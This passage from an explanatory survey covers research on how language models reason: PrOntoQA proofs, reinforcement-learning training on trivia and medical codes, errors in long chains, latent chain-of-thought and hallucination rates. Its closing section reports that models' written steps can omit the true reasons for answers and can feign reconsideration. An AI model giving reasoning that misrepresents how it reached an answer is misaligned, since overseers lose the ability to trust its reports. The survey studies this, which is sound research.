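The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, as thinking of Sydney and Melbourne might remind a person of Canberra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had recalled in its reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. When they put this short list in the prompt and switched reasoning off, Gemini still got most of the benefit of reasoning.

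### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, checked every step. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, contains short chains of classes with properties attached. In one example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. Fae is a cat, and the model has to decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The sentences are so regular that a program can translate each step the model writes back into logic and test whether it follows.

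The researchers used three kinds of class system: true ones that matched the real world, false ones with claims such as "All mammals are cats", and fictional ones with invented words such as "wumpus". Each prompt included eight worked examples. Of the GPT-3 versions they tested, only the most capable, text-davinci-002, did better than chance.

On fictional questions with five hops, about 93% of this model's steps were valid and followed the intended proof. Its proofs mostly went wrong where more than one valid step was possible. From "Fae is a carnivore", the model might conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help answer the question about herbivores. The more steps it took in that direction, the less likely it was to return to the intended proof. ProofWriter's iterative version avoided such choices by deriving every possible conclusion.

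With five hops and the rules listed in the reverse of the order needed, accuracy on fictional questions fell to chance. On questions about real categories, accuracy did not drop between three and five hops, because the model could skip steps using what it already knew. Remembered facts helped the model reason over stated ones, so a test with familiar content can overstate how well a model follows a proof.

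These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 Prolog test, which has many more forks, open reasoning models solved almost all the depth-4 problems and struggled only with much deeper proofs.

### Training a model to reason

Developers can train a model to reason by checking only its final answers, without showing it examples of good reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, this way on trivia questions.

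The model made eight attempts at each question. An attempt scored 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 if it contained the right answer among other words and 0 otherwise, with a deduction of 0.1 for the wrong format. The training algorithm then subtracted the average score of the eight attempts from each score. For example, if two attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the two correct attempts get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The algorithm made an attempt's tokens more probable if the result of the subtraction was positive and less probable if it was negative.

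This reward does not directly depend on the steps or their length. But on problems where working through more steps leads to more right answers, longer attempts will receive more of the positive scores, so the model will learn to write longer attempts. Models trained this way on mathematics and code reason step by step without being prompted to.

On trivia, the reasoning hardly grew after training, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, yet recall rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Gains on four other question sets ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 points. Ma and Hewitt saw no improvement in the reasoning itself, and the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner.

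Writing out the steps may help more with hierarchical knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes mean. For example, code 57.95 stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model can work out the meaning in stages, going from the chapter to the range 57.0–57.99 and then to the procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model the researchers paired with it.

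| Instruction in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| Explain the answer | 63.2 | 79.0 |
| Go through the hierarchy first | 71.7 | 79.2 |

Instructing DeepSeek-V3 to go through the hierarchy removed about two thirds of the gap, so the model must have stored many of the codes it had failed to recall. The two models differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

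A second experiment came closer to doing so. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions about rare facts that it could not answer, then tested it on common facts that it had also failed to recall. The two sets shared no types of relation, so the training could not have supplied the answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the common facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 1.0%. Most of the gain came from learning from fresh attempts. The model reached only 2.4% when it trained repeatedly on correct answers it had produced before training began, but 9.6% when it kept producing new ones.

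The improvement is real but small, since the models still missed about nine in ten of these common facts. There is also some evidence that reasoning matters more for longer paths through a hierarchy. When asked to find the nearest category shared by two patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 recalled short paths more accurately than DeepSeek-R1 but longer paths less accurately. However, each path length had only 20 questions.

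### Chains longer than those in training

Models that write out their steps become less accurate as the chain grows, although they could in principle repeat the same operation as often as a question requires. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four open models, among them Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, on seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and tracking a state through up to 50 actions.

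Dziri and colleagues' formula treats every step as equally likely to fail. Li and colleagues found instead that one or two kinds of mistake caused most of the decline in each task, while the rest stayed about as common as before. In the task with 50 actions, recalling the wrong name accounted for 78.6% of the errors. Finding the right item for the next step was therefore harder than carrying out the step. Models seem to lose their place in a similar way when they count a long row of identical letters.

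At these points, the layers contained evidence for both the right word and the wrong one, and certain attention heads strengthened the wrong one. Switching off a single head often restored the right prediction. Li and colleagues trained a small network to choose which head to switch off whenever the model seemed uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.8 points on average. If the system knew exactly where each error would occur, average accuracy would still be only 61.3%, up from 41.7%.

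### Steps kept as hidden vectors

Writing steps in words is slow, so some researchers have trained models to keep them as lists of numbers instead. The model feeds its internal activity back in as input several times before it answers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines one such method, CODI, which trains a model to imitate the internal state it would have reached by writing the steps out.

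One experiment tested a three-layer transformer on a task in which each step depends on the one before. The model must multiply the current number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 3, 6 and 4, it should get 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, then 19 × 4 + 1 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 27.

With two or three hops, the researchers could read the intermediate results from the hidden steps. In the two-hop task, changing the early hidden steps changed the answer, so the model used them. With four or more hops, the researchers could usually find only the last one or two intermediate results. The model seemed to have compressed the earlier steps rather than carried them out one by one.

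Working modulo 50 makes such compression possible. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the model no longer needs to distinguish between them. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus instead, multiplying by anything except 0 kept different numbers different. Accuracy fell, and the signs of step-by-step computation mostly disappeared.

This result comes from one method in a very small network, and larger networks may do better. But according to He and colleagues' theory, a fixed number of hidden steps adds only a fixed amount of depth in a network of any size, so the number of hidden steps has to grow with the problem, just as the number of written steps does.

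### A valid chain from a wrong fact

If a model writes "The singer of Imagine is Paul McCartney", its answer about the singer's spouse will be wrong even if the next step correctly recalls whom McCartney married. RoBERTa made the same kind of error in 2020 when it reasoned from false information about classes. Writing the false fact down may make it harder to correct, because it becomes part of the input, which current models tend to follow.

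Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the factual claims in Gemini's reasoning. Reasoning chains that contained a false claim were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Accuracy rose when they favored attempts whose claims had all passed the check. This remedy needs an outside source because the model may not detect its own mistakes.

A model could also stop when it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with its AA-Omniscience set of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it got only 10% of all the questions wrong.

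A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows more. The test also judges only final answers, and a model that declines a direct question might still rely on a guess in the middle of a longer chain of reasoning.

### Do the steps show how the model got its answer?

Erasing the steps shows that an answer depends on what they contain, but the steps may still be misleading about how the model reached it. He et al. cite earlier studies in which models often left out the true reasons for their answers. Their own theorems hold even if nobody can read the steps.

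How much the written steps reveal about a model's computation probably depends on the task. In the rotation task, the model could not have found the answer without the intermediate orientations, so its computation had to use them. In PrOntoQA, models that gave more right answers also wrote more valid proofs, when Saparov and He counted proofs with skipped steps as valid. In factual recall, however, Gemini benefited from repeating "Let me think.", which reveals nothing about what the model computed.

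Some steps only look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers about medical codes from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In 80% of them, the model used words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait", but never really gave up its first guess.
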